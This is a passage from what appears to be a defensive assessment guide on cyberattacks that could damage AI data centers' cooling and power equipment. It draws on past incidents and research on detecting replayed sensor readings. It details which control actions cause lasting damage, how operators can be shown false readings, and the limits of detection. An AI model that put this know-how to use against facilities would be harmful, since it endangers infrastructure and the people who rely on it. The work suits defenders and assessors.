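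The attackers also interfered with gas pressure control. Relief valves opened and released the refrigerant into the air, and three compressors were damaged beyond repair. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) reports that the company stopped operating for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. Restoring the settings could not fix the compressors, so the physical damage determined how long the plant stayed closed.

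Published accounts differ on how the compressors failed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the damage to liquid refrigerant flooding the compressors. Omri Segev Moyal, the head of Profero, told NPR that they were overworked until they smoked. Both could be true, since a flooded compressor works much harder than a normal one.

Almost all of the technical detail comes from Profero, which has a commercial interest in publicizing the case. NPR also obtained a propaganda video in which a group called Cyber Isnaad Front claimed responsibility for the attack. Moyal is confident that the group consists of Iranian military hackers, and Ari Ben Am, a researcher who has followed it for years, also says it works for Iran's military. The video makes it hard to doubt that an attack took place, but it doesn't confirm Profero's explanation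 of how the compressors broke.

### The attacks on supermarkets and other stores

Attacks on refrigeration have since spread to other countries. NPR lists attacks at US military bases in August 2026, at French supermarkets in October, and at food stores in several other European countries in early November. In August it was still uncertain whether the military refrigerators had been hacked, and a post on Bruce Schneier's blog that month was titled *Is Someone Hacking DoD Refrigerators?* (2026).

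The French attack was the largest. Attackers turned refrigerators and freezers into heaters on the night of October 11, according to Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026). They reportedly misused the defrost function, which normally melts ice off the cooling coils. Some units reached 50 degrees C, and several stores reportedly had fires. At least 350 supermarkets were affected, according to early reports. In *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*, Kovacs (2026) put the number at about 700 and reported that the attack affected controllers from more than one manufacturer.

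The next wave hit chains in at least seven more countries: Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* reports that the wave disrupted more than 100 stores. Moyal believes the attackers practiced in Israel before moving on to Europe and the United States, but investigators have not established a connection or identified the hackers behind the later attacks. Attacks on store refrigeration are older than this campaign. The manufacturer Danfoss says similar attacks in 2022 targeted 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel.

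gHale (2026), in *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*, describes a fact sheet that CISA, the FBI and three US government departments issued in response. It warns that attackers who change the temperature could cause fires, ruin stock and affect how long the equipment lasts. So far, the reports from Europe are mostly about spoiled food, with losses in the millions of euros in France, and a few fires. The three compressors in Israel are still an unusual result among attacks on hundreds of sites.

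### What carries over to a data center chiller

A data center chiller works on the same principle as the Israeli plant. A compressor squeezes a refrigerant, which gives off heat to the outside and then absorbs more heat from the water. Both systems need a controller to keep the refrigerant at safe pressures and temperatures, and liquid in the wrong place can wreck either compressor. Attackers could also misuse a chiller's ordinary settings without installing malware on its controller. If they erased the configuration, the owner would have the same slow job of rebuilding it.

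Both Israeli systems used carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. On a warm day, the high-pressure side of such a plant may run at around 90 times atmospheric pressure, compared with about 10 for R-134a, a common refrigerant in large chillers. When a carbon dioxide plant stops and warms up, its pressure can climb until the relief valves open, whereas a stopped R-134a chiller can normally stand at room temperature without releasing any refrigerant. An attacker could not simply repeat the Israeli method on an R-134a chiller, but might be able to break its compressor in other ways.

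Chillers also tend to have better built-in protection. Contractors usually assemble a food plant's refrigeration on site from separate compressors, valves and controllers, then configure it for that plant. A large chiller normally comes from the factory as one machine with the manufacturer's own controller, which stops the compressor when a pressure or temperature goes out of range. The BMS can typically start and stop the chiller and change the water temperature, but it can't change those limits. (Some protections are mechanical switches that no software can alter.)

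The possible damage therefore depends on which systems an attacker can reach. Malware on the BMS server could probably shut down the cooling, but breaking a compressor would usually require changes to the chiller's own controller. At many sites, only a service technician with the manufacturer's software can make such changes. The assessor should confirm this for each chiller model, because some manufacturers also allow them over the network.

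The misuse of the defrost function has no real equivalent in a water chiller, which has no display cabinets to defrost. Attackers don't need one, because a data center's servers produce enough heat to reach their temperature limits within minutes of losing cooling, while a freezer without cooling takes many hours to warm up unless something heats it.

Internet exposure is the clearest difference. Two days after the French attack, Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss refrigeration controllers whose control pages anyone could reach over the internet, although investigators don't know whether the attackers used this route. The Israeli attackers entered through office networks. Neither route would exist at a truly isolated site. An air gap covers two of the US fact sheet's eight recommendations, removing internet exposure and isolating OT. The other six still apply, including reviewing how far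 anyone can move a setpoint.

Isolation would also have prevented the Israeli attackers from experimenting. Moyal says they tried simple changes first, then many configurations in quick succession until the compressors failed. He thinks AI helped them. Without a return channel, they would have had to find a working method before the attack.

Spare machines make lasting damage harder as well. The two halls at Australia East had seven chillers and needed four, so an attacker would have had to break four of them to keep the halls from running normally. Breaking four would be easier if the chillers were identical. The attacker would also have to break them before the staff noticed the first failure and disconnected the rest from the network.

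The table is a rough starting point for ranking the commands in the inventory. A particular site may do better or worse, depending on its equipment.

| What the intruder can do | Likely result | Worse result to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the water temperature | Servers slow down, or nothing happens | Automatic shutdown |
| Stop all the chillers | Servers shut down within minutes | Heat damage to disks and network equipment |
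| Stop the pumps or close main valves | Servers shut down within seconds | Damage to parts without their own temperature limits |
| Change a chiller's protective limits or program | The chiller stops | A destroyed compressor |

The right-hand column matters most for equipment that the owner can't replace quickly. A data center can keep spare disks and pumps, but manufacturers usually build large chillers to order, and delivery can take many months. The assessor should treat a service laptop that can change the protective limits on every chiller as a more serious risk than a BMS server that can only switch the chillers off.

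## Judging the damage possible through switchgear and backup power controls

Opening the right breakers stops an AI data center faster than shutting down its chillers, because servers switch off within a fraction of a second of losing power. The outage is usually short, since staff can close the breakers again, by hand if necessary, and restart the training run from its last save. Losing a transformer or generator is much worse, but an intruder would normally have to defeat the equipment's protection as well as misuse its controls to destroy one.

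Attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 by opening breakers, and both times power returned within hours. The best-known case of a large generator being wrecked through its breaker is a US government test in 2007.

### What each device can do

A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a very large current. Many modern protective relays open the breaker during a fault and also carry out operators' commands to open and close it. Someone who takes over such a relay controls both the breaker and the fault protection.

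Transfer controls switch the site between the utility supply and the backup generators. They start the generators, wait until the voltage is steady, and operate the breakers in the right order. Until the generators take over, the UPS runs the servers from its batteries. Normally, it converts the incoming power to direct current, which charges the batteries, and then back to alternating current for the servers. If its electronics fail, a bypass usually connects the servers straight to the incoming supply. Rack power units distribute electricity to the individual servers, and many let staff switch single outlets on and off over the network.

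The table separates the interruptions an intruder could cause from the lasting damage an assessor should try to rule out.

| Device | Loss of supply | Lasting damage to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker | A circuit stays dead until someone closes the breaker | A generator or large motor breaks when reconnected out of step |
| Protective relay | The breaker opens although there is no fault | A real fault burns a cable or transformer because the breaker stays closed |
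| Transfer controls | The generators don't start or don't take over | A generator breaks when connected to a live supply out of step |
| UPS | The servers lose power, or run with no working battery behind them | Bad charging ruins the batteries or starts a fire |
| Rack power unit | Racks or single servers switch off | Usually none beyond unsaved work |

A disabled relay does no harm until a fault occurs. Suppose a serious fault hits a particular circuit once in 20 years on average, and an intruder disables its relay for six months. The chance of a fault in that time is about 2.5 percent. If one did occur, another relay closer to the utility supply would probably disconnect the circuit, although more slowly, and some circuits also have fuses, which contain no software. Disabling a relay is therefore unlikely to burn out a transformer unless the intruder can wait a long time or cause the fault.

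### The Aurora test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by operating its breaker. INCIBE's *Aurora vulnerability* (2019) gives the generator's output as 2.25 megawatts, about the same as many data center backup generators.

A generator connected to the grid has to turn in step with it. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a report from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, explains that a device normally checks that the voltage, frequency and phase match on both sides of the breaker before letting it close. If they don't, a large current flows when the breaker closes and wrenches the generator's shaft. In the Aurora test, engineers deliberately reconnected a generator out of step several times until it failed. The report notes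 that a switching mistake could do the same damage.

According to Waltman's *Aurora*, the three-minute test took almost a year to plan and was part of a project that cost over two million dollars. The account draws on 840 pages that the Department of Homeland Security released in 2014 after a request for files on an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

People still disagree about how much hacking the test involved. An account in Gizmodo attributes the result to 21 lines of malicious code. Joe Weiss, the control-system engineer who suspected an attack at Australia East, writes in Control Global's *18 years later* that the engineers used no code and did not change the relays' settings. If Weiss is right, the test is more worrying for an assessor, because an intruder would need only the ordinary ability to operate the breaker.

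The test proved that this kind of attack can physically damage a full-size generator. It did not show that an outsider could reach the relay at a defended site, or that a generator with suitable protection would break. In *An Old Guys Perspective of Cyber*, a talk from the same laboratory, Rohde (2024) says only that the test showed how a cyberattack "might cause physical damage."

The industry was slow to respond. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued a notice in July 2007 and a recommendation in October 2010, which required nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners to report their progress every six months. A year later, EPRI found that most utility protection staff still knew little about the problem.

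How far the test applies to a data center depends on how the site uses its generators. Many standby generators run only while the site is disconnected from the utility, so a bad connection is possible only when the site switches back, if the two supplies briefly overlap, or when several generators join to share the load. A site with its own power plant running alongside the grid is exposed all the time.

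Data centers with their own power generation are becoming more common because grid connections are slow. Song and colleagues report that since December 2025 Ireland's grid operator has required large data centers to provide generation on site or nearby. PJM, a large US grid operator, has planned a faster connection process for projects that bring their own generation.

Weiss warns that motors on the same circuits could also break, including those owned by a utility's customers. At a data center these would be the large motors in chillers and pumps. Motors behind electronic speed drives are less exposed, since the drive separates them from the supply.

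### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour and cut power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* found that several people had operated the breakers remotely, probably with stolen logins. The investigators relied on interviews with the companies' staff and could not examine the technical evidence. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

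The attackers cut the power with the distributors' own control software, after locking the operators out of their workstations. Many early reports blamed malware found on the distributors' computers, but E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by an industry warning center and a security training institute, concludes that none of it could have caused the blackout. The attackers used the malware to get in and to delay the recovery.

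Crews restored power by switching to manual operation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) reports that the outage lasted less than four hours and involved about 53 substations. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, says that some customers waited up to six hours.

The control systems took much longer to recover. The attackers had ruined the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so new workstations alone would not have restored remote control. According to Dragos, some locations had no automated control for up to a year. A data center could likewise have its power back but need staff to operate the switchgear by hand for months.

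CISA reports that the attackers also used the remote management page of UPS equipment to schedule it to disconnect its servers. According to E-ISAC and SANS, at least one company lost power in its own buildings or server rooms after the blackout as a result. A UPS that staff can manage over a network can therefore be used to cut power to the equipment it protects.

### The 2016 attack on protective relays

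On December 17, 2016, attackers switched off a single transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting off 200 megawatts of demand, more than in the previous year's attack. Idaho National Laboratory reports that manual switching restored the supply in an hour and a quarter.

The 2015 attackers had needed a live connection to the distributors' control systems, but this time malware known as Crashoverride or Industroyer could find the equipment and operate the breakers itself. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls it the first malware to produce the physical effect of a grid attack semi-autonomously. Idaho National Laboratory points out that attackers now only had to get the program onto the right network and provide a trigger. That would suit an attack on an isolated site, although the Kyiv substation was not isolated, and Dragos found that the malware also tried to contact an outside server for instructions.

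The program included a tool for disabling protective relays. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarizes a later analysis by Joe Slowik of Dragos, who believes the attackers expected staff to restore power quickly by hand. With the relays disabled, a surge at that moment could have damaged transmission equipment and extended the outage to months or longer. The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the attackers reached fewer control systems than they had intended.

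The tool itself and the order of the attack's steps are fairly strong evidence for this plan, since disabling relays adds nothing to a simple blackout. It is much less certain that the plan could have worked. Slowik himself noted that other safeguards might have prevented the damage. In 2017 Dragos had expected outages from this malware to last hours or perhaps a few days, so the estimate of months depends on the relay attack succeeding.

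The same risk exists when a data center's staff restore power after an unexplained shutdown. They will be under pressure to close the breakers before they know whether the relays still work.

### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such attacks, they mainly destroyed the software in remote terminal units, which grid companies use to monitor and operate substations from a distance. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power.

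The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation, according to CERT Polska, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid. On the same day, they tried to erase the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt.

Each farm had a remote access page on the internet that required only a password, and many devices still had their default passwords. An air gap would have kept these attackers out, but the owner of an isolated site may feel less urgency about changing default passwords, and malware on a technician's laptop could still use them.

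A breaker normally stays in its last position when the device that commands it fails, which is why destroying the controllers did not stop the electricity. But at two farms the attackers also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down, could not restart, and so could not open their breakers. The owner of an AI site in this position would have to choose between running a circuit without its main protection and switching it off until a replacement relay was ready. Iran faced a similar choice after its centrifuges failed, and it shut down cascades as a precaution.

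### How these cases compare with Stuxnet

| Case | In common with Stuxnet | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2007 | Ordinary commands broke rotating machinery | A break-in at a real plant, and any attempt to hide |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Long study of the target, then misuse of its own controls | Malware that could carry out the attack alone |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware that operated the equipment, and an attempt on the protection | Physical damage |
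| Poland, 2025 | Corrupted software inside control devices | Any interruption of the process |

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland wanted an immediate effect, so they had little reason to hide it for long. An attacker who wanted to slowly wear out a data center's electrical equipment would need more of Stuxnet's methods than any of those attackers used.

Crashoverride, the 2016 malware, was also less specialized than Stuxnet. Dragos thought that nobody could reasonably reuse Stuxnet's payload outside Natanz, but that attackers could immediately use Crashoverride against other European grids because it relied on common protocols rather than one manufacturer's equipment. A data center's power system resembles a substation more than a centrifuge plant, so an attacker could probably prepare a shutdown from fairly general knowledge, though lasting damage would still require details of the site.

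### Duplicated supplies that fail together

Large data centers usually bring power to their most important servers along two separate paths. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which each path has its own transformers, UPS and power distribution units. Either path can carry the full load, so a server connected to both keeps running when one fails. This protects well against a burnt-out transformer, but much less well against an error present in both paths.

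Relay settings are an easy example. Suppose the servers draw 8 megawatts, 4 on each of two power paths, and an engineer loads a file into the relays on both paths that mistakenly sets the limit to 6 megawatts. Everything works for years, until one path fails. The other then has to carry all 8 megawatts, and its relay disconnects it. An intruder who changed that file would cause the same failure, and a technician who compared the two relays would find matching settings.

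The two UPS systems often come from one manufacturer and run the same software, so a bad update could disable both, particularly if staff install it on both in the same week. One management server may also be able to switch off both systems. Similarly, a single console for rack power units can often cut power to both of a server's cords. At ordinary data centers, these units are often poorly separated from the internet, as Claroty's figures showed.

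Both paths may depend on one group of generators with a shared controller. If the utility supply fails and this controller doesn't start the generators, the batteries on both paths run out within minutes of each other. Testing each UPS on its own would not reveal this.

The breakers and relays also need power, generally from their own small battery system. Idaho National Laboratory built a training exercise around such a system at a substation in an invented country. In one scenario, intruders change the configuration so that the batteries no longer charge properly, prevent operators from being warned, and then open the breakers. Without the batteries, staff lose remote and automatic control, and recharging can take up to 24 hours. The scenario is fictional, but it is a good reason to check whether both paths at an AI site rely on one control battery.

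For each pair of devices, an assessor can list each device's software version, settings file, management server and the laptop used to program it. If the two devices share any of these, they can fail together.

A momentary loss of supply may stop the chillers, as the voltage dip at Australia East did, even if the UPS keeps all the servers running. The assessor should therefore check what each power path feeds besides the servers.

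### Why replacement times matter

Staff can correct a wrong relay setting within minutes of finding it and can easily replace a rack power unit from stock. But large transformers are usually built to order. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, because so many other projects need them.

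A hypothetical site needs 90 megawatts and has four 30-megawatt transformers. It can lose one without any effect on the servers. If it loses two, it has 60 megawatts left and must switch off a third of its load. If one replacement takes 18 months, the site loses the equivalent of six months of full operation, or about 4,400 hours. A blackout like the one in 2015 would stop work for at most six hours, plus the time to restart. Leaving out restart time, destroying two transformers would eliminate more than 700 times as much computing as opening the breakers, so it deserves attention even if it is hundreds of times less likely.

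The real difference would often be smaller, because the owner might rent a transformer, buy one meant for another project, or move the training run to a different site. An owner who has only one suitable site, or who cannot let the model leave an isolated network, would have fewer of these options.

Destroying a data center's backup generators would not stop the servers while the utility supply works, and staff might keep training models with less protection against outages until replacements arrive. At a site that generates its own power, damage to the generators would immediately reduce capacity.

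### Disturbing the power supply from the servers

In the Bit2Watt attack, Ji and colleagues showed that an ordinary data center customer could run programs that make its AI chips alternate rapidly between high and low power, without changing any controller. The resulting fluctuations could distort the electricity supply, overheat power equipment or trip protective relays.

In hardware tests, Ji and colleagues measured six models of graphics processor and made their power draw swing thousands of times a second. They also built a small power system that included six processors, a UPS and a solar inverter, which converts solar power to alternating current. The system's total load was about 8 kilowatts. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, but the UPS turned some of it into slower disturbances. The ripple on the UPS's internal supply rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent,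 above the suggested limit.

The alarming results come from simulations, and nobody has shown them on real equipment. In a simulated 1-megawatt system with 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar, 1,000 processors raised the distortion of the current to 46.8 percent, against a guideline of 13 percent, and made the system unstable. The simulation assumed that all 1,000 changed their power use at exactly the same moment. A simulated disturbance to a European transmission network ended with 81 percent of the load disconnected. A large data center with a strong grid connection would behave differently from the small simulated system.

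An isolated site has no outside customers, so the program would have to come from an employee or arrive with other software for the servers. Checking the PLCs and relays for altered programs would not find it. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary power monitoring is mostly too slow to detect the fluctuations reliably. But large training runs already cause big power swings by accident, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have worked on ways to smooth them. Equipment that smooths these swings well should also weaken a deliberate attack.

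Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated two kinds of attack on a data center with its own solar power and batteries. Neither requests that made the AI servers work harder nor small changes to the solar inverters' settings destabilized the supply on their own. Combined at certain times, they made the frequency swing by more than 20 percent. An assessor at a site with its own solar plant should therefore include the inverters in the inventory, even if no single change to them looks dangerous.

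## Testing whether operators could be shown false readings

Staff notice a stopped chiller or an open breaker within minutes, so an attacker who wants to wear equipment out slowly has to hide what is happening. At Natanz, one of Stuxnet's two payloads recorded normal readings and replayed them in place of the current ones. Replay is harder at an AI data center because several kinds of instrument measure the heat from the servers, and the false readings would have to agree with all of them. But these instruments protect the site only if their measurements reach the staff by separate routes.

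### What the control room saw at Natanz

The valve payload, which raised the gas pressure, took 21 snapshots of the sensor readings that reached the S7-417, one per second. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the plant's own program, which kept running and treated the old values as current. According to Langner, the old values also reached the control room screens and would have fooled any alarm software that relied on them.

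McDonald and colleagues found that, in addition to the snapshots, the code stored the normal operating pressure before it closed the valves. It then reopened some valves at one end of a single cascade to get a low pressure reading, which it used later in the deception. If it had failed to measure the normal pressure properly, it skipped this step and used values the attackers had written into it.

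Replaying a short recording produces readings that repeat exactly, whereas real sensor readings vary slightly at random. The attack could last about two hours, long enough for a 21-second recording to repeat more than 300 times. If a plant stored one reading a minute, its log would repeat the same seven values, because 21 seconds and 60 seconds line up every seven minutes. An assessor can use software to search a site's logs for exact repeats like these. The search would miss a much longer recording or one with random noise added, and it works badly on readings rounded so coarsely that they rarely change.

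Analysts disagree about what the speed payload showed the operators. Falliere and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software, while the rotors changed speed. Langner considers this claim the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. By his account, the payload only suspended the plant's program in the S7-315 controller. That program normally copied the current speeds into the controller's memory, where monitoring software could read them. While it was suspended, the memory kept the last normal values. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the frozen values looked right.

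Both accounts may be correct, because they concern different computers. Langner describes the controller, while Falliere and colleagues describe the replaced library file on the Windows computer that communicated with it. McDonald and colleagues' list of the functions this file intercepted supports the account of a replay on the Windows computer. Later versions intercepted seven functions that the 2007 version did not, and judging by their names, most of the seven read or write a controller's values. Whether anyone at Natanz saw the replayed readings is less clear, because Langner could not find a WinCC screen in footage of the control rooms.

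Analysts also disagreed for a time about whether the replay in the valve payload could have run. Falliere and colleagues knew only the copy of the payload in the later versions, which they believed could not start. Langner (2011) replied that the apparently missing data might have belonged to the plant's own program. He had also seen Stuxnet check controllers for one of the payload's data blocks, which would make little sense if the attackers had never loaded the payload. The discovery of the 2007 version largely settled the matter, because its valve payload was complete. By 2013 Langner agreed that the payload no longer ran in the later versions.

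The 21-second replay therefore belongs to the pressure attack. The speed attack relied on frozen values, a simpler replay on Windows, or both.

### Frozen screens, changed limits and silent alarms

An attacker can mislead operators without a recording. The table compares replay with three simpler methods.

| Method | What the staff see | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old readings that vary as usual | Compare them with an instrument that doesn't report through the same controller |
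| Frozen display | The last reading, without any variation | Look for values that stay exactly the same, or a controller clock that has stopped |
| Changed alarm limit | True readings, but no alarm at the usual value | Compare the limits with the approved list |
| Disabled alert | True readings, but no alarm at any value | Take a sensor past its limit and wait for the alarm |

A test that detects one way of falsifying readings can miss another. Many sites have each controller advance a counter every second so that the BMS can detect whether the controller's program is still running. That counter would probably have exposed the suspended program in the speed attack, unless the Windows library had falsified the counter too. But it would not have exposed the valve attack, because the plant's program was still running normally on false inputs.

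Changing the limits, as the attackers did at the Israeli food plant, leaves the true temperature on the screen, where an operator who happens to look may still notice it. Replaying recorded readings deceives even an operator who watches closely.

A technician can test most of the chain from the sensor to the alarm by putting a temperature sensor in warm water while a colleague watches the display. The reading should rise, and the alarm should sound at the approved limit. If the reading doesn't move, the display is frozen, somebody is replaying old values, or the sensor is faulty. Staff need to plan for the test because the controller may start or stop equipment in response to the warm sensor.

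Any such test can miss false readings if it is run at the wrong time. Stuxnet waited weeks between attacks and falsified the readings only during an attack, so a yearly inspection would most likely have fallen on a day when every display was accurate. The site therefore also needs a continuous check.

### What US agencies found in 2026

More recently, attackers have altered operator displays at working plants, according to advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FBI and five other US agencies published it on April 7 and updated it on July 22.

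The agencies reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs in the United States since at least March. The victims included water, energy and government organizations. The hackers tampered with the controllers' project files and manipulated the data on operator displays. In a few cases this interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

The affected controllers were reachable from the internet, so the hackers had no air gap to cross. They connected from rented servers, using the manufacturers' programming software.

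According to the July update, the hackers copied project files from the controllers, then changed or deleted parts of the programs. This disabled shutdown and alarm functions, which allowed equipment to enter unsafe conditions without any warning to the operators. At one organization, the hackers loaded a program that preserved the instructions for later parts of the process but overrode those that kept the process within safe limits. Staff have little reason to look for a changed program when the equipment still does its job.

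The FBI and its partners do not mention recorded readings or data centers, and they do not explain how the hackers altered the displays. The hackers may only have replaced a true number with a false one. The advisory is good evidence that attackers now falsify what operators see, but not that they have replayed recorded readings as Stuxnet did. Isolation would have blocked the route these hackers used, but the same programming software runs on the engineering workstation and on service technicians' laptops, where an intruder could make the same changes.

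### Several measurements of the same heat

The operators at Natanz depended on the controllers for nearly everything they knew about the gas, but the staff of an AI data center have more sources of information. Electrical meters measure the power entering the server halls, almost all of which becomes heat. Sensors in the cooling loop measure how much water flows past the servers and how much it warms up. The chips measure their own temperatures and report them over the servers' network. A slower training job is a less direct sign of overheating, since hot chips slow down.

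Suppose an attacker halves the flow of cooling water and replays normal readings on the BMS. The same heat now goes into half as much water, so the water warms by 20 degrees C instead of 10. The cooling staff see nothing unusual, but the staff running the job can see the chips getting hotter. To hide this, the attacker would also have to falsify temperatures from thousands of servers, and the job would still run more slowly if its chips had slowed down.

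A data center can compare its heat output with its electricity use every few minutes. Natanz had a roughly similar check in its uranium accounts, which could reveal escaping gas, but that kind of comparison takes weeks or months, and poor operation can also waste gas.

Someone has to see both sets of numbers to make these comparisons, but at many companies one team runs the building and another runs the servers. Strict isolation may make this worse, because the owner has good reason to keep the cooling staff off the network that holds the model weights. The site could send the total server power and the highest chip temperatures to the cooling staff through a one-way gateway. Those numbers would reveal very little about the model.

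### Checking the heat against the electricity

The heat that the water carries away follows from its flow and its rise in temperature:

heat removed per second = mass of water per second × heat needed to warm 1 kilogram by 1 degree × temperature rise

Suppose a site's servers draw 10 MW and its pumps move 239 kilograms of water a second, which warms by 10 degrees. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so the water carries away about 10 million joules a second, or 10 MW, which agrees with the electrical meters.

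Suppose an attacker recorded the cooling readings at full load and is replaying them. Part of the training job stops, and the servers' power falls to 6 MW while the water flow stays the same. The water should now warm by only about 6 degrees, but the display still shows a rise of 10. According to the display, the cooling system is removing 10 MW of heat from servers that receive 6 MW of electricity. The staff can tell from this 4 MW mismatch that at least one of the readings is wrong.

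The check works here because the load changed. If the servers had kept drawing 10 MW, the replayed flow and temperatures would still have matched the meters, even if the attacker had halved the actual flow. Chip temperatures are the better warning in that case. A site needs both comparisons because a long training run can hold the load fairly steady for days.

### Where the heat check fails

The check is unreliable if one computer handles both sets of readings. At the invented site with two cooling plants, the electrical meters report to their own server. If that server passes its numbers to the BMS, and the BMS calculates the balance, malware on the BMS can change either number or display a false balance that looks right. The assessor should trace each reading from the instrument to the screen and list every device it passes through. Any device that handles both sides of the comparison could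 falsify it. It is safer to calculate the balance on a separate computer that takes the meter readings directly. A technician can also occasionally check the flow with a portable meter clamped to the outside of the pipe.

Sensor errors limit how small a mismatch the staff can detect. Suppose each of the two water temperature sensors may be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the flow meter by 3 percent and the electrical meter by 1 percent. In the worst case, the temperature errors change a 10-degree rise by 4 percent, and the total error is about 8 percent, or 0.8 MW. A 4 MW mismatch is easy to see, but an attacker could hide a falsification of half a megawatt. The staff can detect smaller falsifications by recording the usual discrepancy and looking for changes in it, since many sensor errors stay fairly constant.

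Stored heat can cause a false alarm. If the loop holds 100 cubic meters, the water takes about seven minutes to go around it at this flow, so the temperatures lag behind a sudden change in load. The staff can allow for this by comparing averages over perhaps half an hour. A storage tank causes longer differences. For about 52 minutes, chillers filling a 300-cubic-meter tank with water 10 degrees colder than before can remove 4 MW more heat than the servers produce. Measuring the water just before and after the servers, rather than at the chillers, mostly avoids this problem.

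The most serious gap is slow wear. Malware might make a chiller start and stop much more often than necessary. The water would still carry away 10 MW and the chips would stay cool, so none of the comparisons would show a discrepancy while the compressor's motor wore out. Langner believes the valve attack had a similar aim, which was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack. Staff would need to measure the machine itself to notice this kind of damage. A vibration sensor could help, as could a power meter on the chiller's supply cable, which would record every start without relying on the chiller's controller.

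### Adding a small disturbance on purpose

Control engineers have worked on detecting replayed sensor readings since before anyone discovered Stuxnet. In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to a controller's commands. The signal, now usually called a watermark, slightly disturbs the equipment, and the sensors should pick up the effect. A recording would show the effects of earlier signals instead of the current one.

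The disturbance is useful because the usual detector can fail completely. That detector predicts the next measurement and raises an alarm if the one it receives is too different. But it also uses the measurements it receives to correct its predictions, so during a replay it soon follows the recording, which came from the same plant in normal operation. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) explains that under some conditions the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm on 1 percent of normal readings will then do so on about 1 percent of replayed ones, so staff can't use its alarms to tell a replay from normal operation.

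A derivation in Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, shows approximately how much a disturbance helps. In simplified form:

error variance during replay = normal variance + effect of the old disturbance + effect of the current one

Variance measures how widely the prediction errors spread. If each disturbance contributes as much variance as the normal errors do, the total triples, and a typical error becomes about 1.7 times as large. It would usually take a series of readings to tell whether they are false.

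Tests on real equipment support the idea. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compared four detectors and found that they performed about equally well on its measure of how much an attacker could do without raising an alarm. But on a real system, only the detector that used watermarking could detect a certain class of attacks.

In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) tested a watermark on a small electric motor of the kind used in 3D printers. They replayed old position readings while reversing the motor's control signal, and the detector indicated an attack with certainty within five samples. They had set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. At one reading a second, alerting staff to every reading over the threshold would produce more than 400 false alarms a day, so a practical detector has to combine many readings,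 as theirs did. The test shows that detection can be fast, but a single demonstration can't establish how often the method would miss an attack.

A stronger disturbance is easier to detect but interferes more with the machine's work. Aftabi and colleagues used machine learning to adjust the disturbance's strength, and tested different goals in simulations of a machine tool controller. When the software balanced detection against energy use and performance, its confidence that an attack was under way averaged 0.86 out of 1. When its only goal was to save energy, it made the disturbance so weak that confidence averaged 0.11. When its only goal was detection, average confidence reached 0.985, but it disturbed the machine's normal operation about 100 times as much as the balanced version did.

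Parameshwaran and colleagues report both detection and false-alarm rates for a simulated robot arm that steers by camera. With the disturbance, their detector caught 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised an alarm before the replay started. Without the disturbance, it caught no replays. The detector also falsely flagged 6 of 30 normal runs, or 20 percent. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 39 percent.

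A data center that checked its cooling once a day with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would get a false alarm about every five days. After a few months, the staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. Their first response should therefore be a simple check they can do without shutting anything down, such as reading a gauge by hand.

None of these tests involved a data center's cooling, which reacts much more slowly than a motor or robot arm. If each useful comparison took seven minutes, the time for water to go around the loop, five would take 35 minutes. That would be too slow to protect the servers from a sudden loss of cooling, but fast enough to expose an attack meant to last for weeks.

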